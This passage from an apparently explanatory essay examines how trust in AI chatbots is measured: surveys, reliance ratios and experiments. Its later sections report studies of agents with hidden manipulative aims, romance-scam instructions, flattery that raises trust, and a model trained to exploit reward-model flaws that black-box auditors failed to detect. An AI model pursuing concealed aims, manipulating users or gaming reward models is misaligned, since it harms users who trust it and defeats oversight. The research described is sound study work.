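Population surveys avoid the problem of departing users by also asking people who don't use AI, but non-users answer from AI's reputation instead of experience. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), for example, put its trust questions to all respondents, whether or not they had used a language model. It asked separately about trust in six kinds of information, two per respondent, which partly answers O'Neill's question, "to do what?"

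The largest recent study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers AI in general. The project, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times reported that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, so at least a fifth used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

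Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 respondents conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, but some of the increase could come from a change in the question's wording. Earlier surveys asked, "Have you ever used an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Copilot?"

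Americans have also become more familiar with AI. When asked "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?", 48% answered "a lot" in 2026, compared with 26% in December 2022, although Pew Research Center changed the wording of this question too. But The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that 59% distrusted companies on AI and 40% expected AI to harm society. In a separate annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

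For financial advice, the gap runs in the other direction. Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026, according to Morga (2026). Among adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI for it (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Only about three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so about 14% of all adults had used AI for it. The title of Morga's article, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, therefore overstates the result.

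The survey also asked all adults how much confidence they had in each source's expertise in managing money. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI, roughly twice the share who had used it, but only 3% had a great deal. Financial advisers had the confidence of 79%, at least to some degree, but only 32% of those seeking guidance had consulted one. Cost probably explains part of that gap. Musso and Kappes found that people who prefer a human adviser may still take an AI system's advice. Across generations, however, higher use accompanied higher confidence, and baby boomers were lowest on both.

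None of these surveys is evidence about a particular model. A person who distrusts "AI" may be thinking of facial recognition, job losses or a chatbot she tried in 2023. Someone who distrusts AI companies may object to their lobbying but find their chatbots honest, and another may admire a company whose latest model deceives its users. If public trust in AI rose by ten points next year, the company in the example could not attribute any of the increase to its own update.

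### Separating the causes

The company could separate most of these causes by giving the update to a random half of its users and surveying the same people in both groups before and after. Suppose average trust starts at 4.8 in both groups and rises to 5.2 with the old chatbot and 5.4 with the new one. The update would account for 0.2 points of the 0.6-point rise in the updated group. The other 0.4 would come from whatever affected both groups, such as learning, familiarity or favourable news coverage.

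The company would also have to survey the people who left. If the update drove away more of the distrustful users than the old version did, comparing only the remaining users would make the update look better than it was. The two groups should have similar experience with chatbots and a similar general tendency to trust machines, which random assignment makes likely in a large sample. A second survey after a month or more would be worthwhile, given how much first impressions faded in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

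To separate learning from familiarity, the company would need to ask users how much they trust the chatbot for specific tasks. If users are learning, their trust should rise for tasks the chatbot does well and fall for those it does badly, whereas if they are only getting used to it, their trust should rise for both. The company would also need its own measurements of the chatbot's performance on each task.

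Random assignment can show that an update raised trust in a chatbot, but not that the update made the chatbot better, because in Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments flattery also raised trust.

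## Tests against a known answer: appropriate reliance and planted faults

A trust score can't show whether a system deserves trust, so researchers also need a measure of the system that doesn't depend on users' opinions. The simplest way to get one is to give people a task with known answers and see whether they follow the system when it is wrong. Researchers can also plant a fault in the system and check whether users trust it less.

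### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In their method, a person answers a question, sees the system's advice and then gives a final answer. They calculate two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

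relative AI reliance = wrong answers the person corrects after correct advice / all cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is correct

relative self-reliance = correct answers the person keeps despite wrong advice / all cases where the person starts correct and the advice is wrong

Someone who always follows advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person can score highly on both only by telling good advice from bad.

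Suppose two groups answer yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI system. In 40 cases, the person's first answer is wrong and the system's is right. In another 20, the person's first answer is right and the system's is wrong.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Switched to correct advice | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 32 of 40 (0.80) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
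| Final answers correct | 38 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Group X trusts the system more and does worse. Its members follow 90% of the good advice and 90% of the bad advice, so they show no ability to tell them apart. They would have got 40 answers right by following everything. Group Y follows 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, so its acceptance of a piece of advice has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the advice being correct, compared with 1 for group X.

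If the system were more accurate, and right in 58 of the 60 disagreements, group X would get about 52 answers right and group Y 48. Group X's higher trust would then look justified, but the group would still accept nine-tenths of the bad advice. This matters for alignment because a misaligned system may give good advice nearly all the time. The bookkeeper's system matched almost every receipt correctly, so group X's habits would have worked for her until she reached an invented one.

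### How researchers count over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and ten used an older approach that checks only whether the person's final answer matches good advice and differs from bad advice. The two approaches differ when the person and the system agree from the start. If a person gives a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the system and keeps it, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude such cases because the person might have kept the answer without any advice.

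The exclusion is reasonable for measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad. But a sycophantic chatbot does much of its damage by agreeing with people who are already wrong, and none of those cases would affect either ratio. The other two experiments used a third approach, which measures whether the system improved or worsened people's decisions and counts such agreement as harmful. Researchers worried about sycophancy should at least report these cases separately.

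The most common measure in the review was the accuracy of people's final answers, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. Accuracy is useful, but participants can raise it by blindly following a good system. Twenty of the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not apply to professionals who know the subject.

Reporting both ratios helps distinguish better judgement from greater compliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but resisted less wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the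 explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. A trust score would be even less able to reveal this because it doesn't separate responses to good and bad advice.

The ratios also require a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. Even when every fact can be checked, selective disclosure can change someone's decision without any false statement, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. For example, an adviser that mentions only its sponsor's products could pass a test of factual accuracy, so researchers would have to judge the recommendation as a whole.

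### Wrong advice and the disappearance of "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response to a question is to decline to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when AI advice is available but wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, almost always got wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

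In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%. The table shows results from the other three experiments, in which some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
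|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would otherwise have declined and to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the fourth experiment, without money at stake, the share of questions that people got wrong rose from 40% to 87%. Of that increase, 30 points came from people declining less often and 17 from fewer correct answers. When money was at stake in the same experiment, people with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct, but they still did worse than people without AI.

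In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, even though people with AI answered correctly about a third as often.

These experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would fail. Several stronger models answered most of them correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't measure trust, and they leave open whether people deferred because they trusted the model or because having an answer in front of them made it feel easier to commit to one. Still, the confidence ratings suggest a problem for any survey given afterward, because someone who feels fairly sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to rate the assistant that supplied it poorly.

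### Trust and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did measure trust. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting but wrong answer. Most participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

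In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were only about 1.16 times as likely to follow a correct answer as a wrong one, so their acceptance of an answer was weak evidence that it was correct. People with access were also more confident overall (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

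After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI on a three-item scale based on the Jian scale. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. Across all three experiments, people with higher trust gained more when the assistant was right and lost more when it was wrong. High trust indicated that people would follow the assistant, but not that they could tell when they should.

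This link between stated trust and behaviour is clearer than the weak average correlation in Patton's review. But people rated their trust after the puzzles, so part of the link may come from reliance on the assistant raising their trust. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, so a company's trust score could also depend on how closely its users check what they read.

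In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback together improved people's judgement. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio for accepting an answer was about 1.6 in this group and 1.1 in the control group. The improvement depended partly on the feedback, which users of a chatbot with a hidden fault don't get.

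### Planting a hidden fault

A system can give wrong answers to puzzles without being misaligned. To test trust scales directly, researchers would give each participant one of two systems without saying which. Both would have the same style and visible skill, but the researchers would have trained one to pursue a concealed aim, such as steering customers towards a sponsor's products when others would suit them better. After a few weeks, all participants would complete the same trust scale.

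The researchers could then calculate how often a random user of the sound system gives a higher score than a random user of the faulty one. A result of 50% would mean individual scores carry no information about the fault, and 100% would mean they separate the systems perfectly. A third group, told about the fault, would show whether knowing about it changes people's scores. The test would need many pairs of systems, however many people used each pair, with faults that vary in how visible they are.

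No published experiment appears to have done all of this. The closest is probably the one in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). 233 people considered imaginary decisions about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed the options with a neutral agent, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or one with the same kind of aim and a set of psychological tactics.

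| Decisions | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

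The financial figures for harmful switches come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives slightly different ones, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim.

In the emotional scenarios, people found the agent with only a hidden aim as helpful as the neutral one, although more than three times as many of their decisions shifted towards harm. A verdict of "helpful" had a likelihood ratio of 1.01 in favour of the neutral agent, so it is useless as evidence. In the financial scenarios, opinions of the agents differed more, and some people spontaneously mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though no one did so about the neutral agent. This supports the idea that specific complaints are better evidence than average ratings. However, each group had only about 40 people, so these differences rest on a few answers, and finding an agent helpful is not the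 same as trusting it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used items from the MDMT in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. All 488 participants asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people towards risky investments when they asked about managing money. The study had no agent without such an aim for comparison. For about half of the participants, the interface labelled manipulative replies and explained the tactics and the aims behind them. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

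| Rating of the agent | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |

People who saw no disclosures rated a manipulative agent above the middle of the scale on every item, including the moral ones. On a 100-point scale, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw disclosures. The agent was the same in both groups, so the differences in trust came from what people knew about it. People who saw disclosures also marked the agent down more for ethics than for capability, which suggests moral items can be useful once users have the relevant evidence.

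The disclosures included a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, which might lower trust in an honest chatbot too, but Smith and colleagues didn't test this. Their interface also took its labels from the agent's own plan for each reply, which users rarely have. When a language model labeled the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels hardly matched those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

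An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers has more of what a direct test needs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,035 people to agents with or without hidden incentives, then asked for their opinions of the agent. The paper focuses on how much people's beliefs changed and whether language models could predict the change. Comparing ratings of the two kinds of agent would be a natural next step.

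Longer contact may not expose a hidden aim either. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants spent seven days messaging partners who followed instructions from romance scams. A language model earned higher trust scores than a human who followed the same instructions. The study had no honest partner for comparison, but a week was evidently enough for a system with a deceptive purpose to win people's trust.

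Experts with better access can do much more. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use in training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give this higher scores. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods such as searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

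Ordinary users are in much the same position as the fourth team, but have less expertise and usually aren't looking for a hidden objective. If specialists searching for a problem didn't find it through conversation, a customer survey is unlikely to, though one team's failure doesn't prove that conversation can never reveal a hidden objective.

### Reporting a trust score

A trust score is easier to interpret when its publisher states which scale it used, who answered, what they could observe, what independent measure accompanies the score and which claim the result supports. Each of these can change the conclusion. The description of users, for instance, should draw on tests of their knowledge and not only on their own ratings of it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies, all from one research program, and found a correlation of only 0.055 between people's ratings of their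 own AI literacy and their scores on tests of it.

The independent measure has to concern the same conduct as the claim. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continually compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness and shows a warning if the gap is too large. In their trials on hiring, financial and legal tasks, the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand. It was then adjusted using an observer's judgements, which did not measure the quality of the answers. A gap between trust and a poor estimate of trustworthiness can be as misleading as the trust score alone.

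If the company in the example wanted to claim that its chatbot gives honest product recommendations, it could report the following.

| What to report | The company's report |
|---|---|
| Scale | The full Jian scale, unaltered, with separate scores for trust and distrust |
| Users | A random sample of customers, surveyed before and after the update, including those who stopped using the chatbot |
| What they could observe | The chatbot's recommendations and manner, but not the products it left out or any payments from sponsors |
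| Independent measure | An outside audit of 500 recommendations, comparing each with the best product available to that customer |
| Claim supported | The survey supports a claim about customers' trust, and the audit supports or undermines the claim about honesty |

If the audit found that the chatbot favoured sponsors, a higher trust score would make the finding more worrying, because more customers would probably follow the biased advice.
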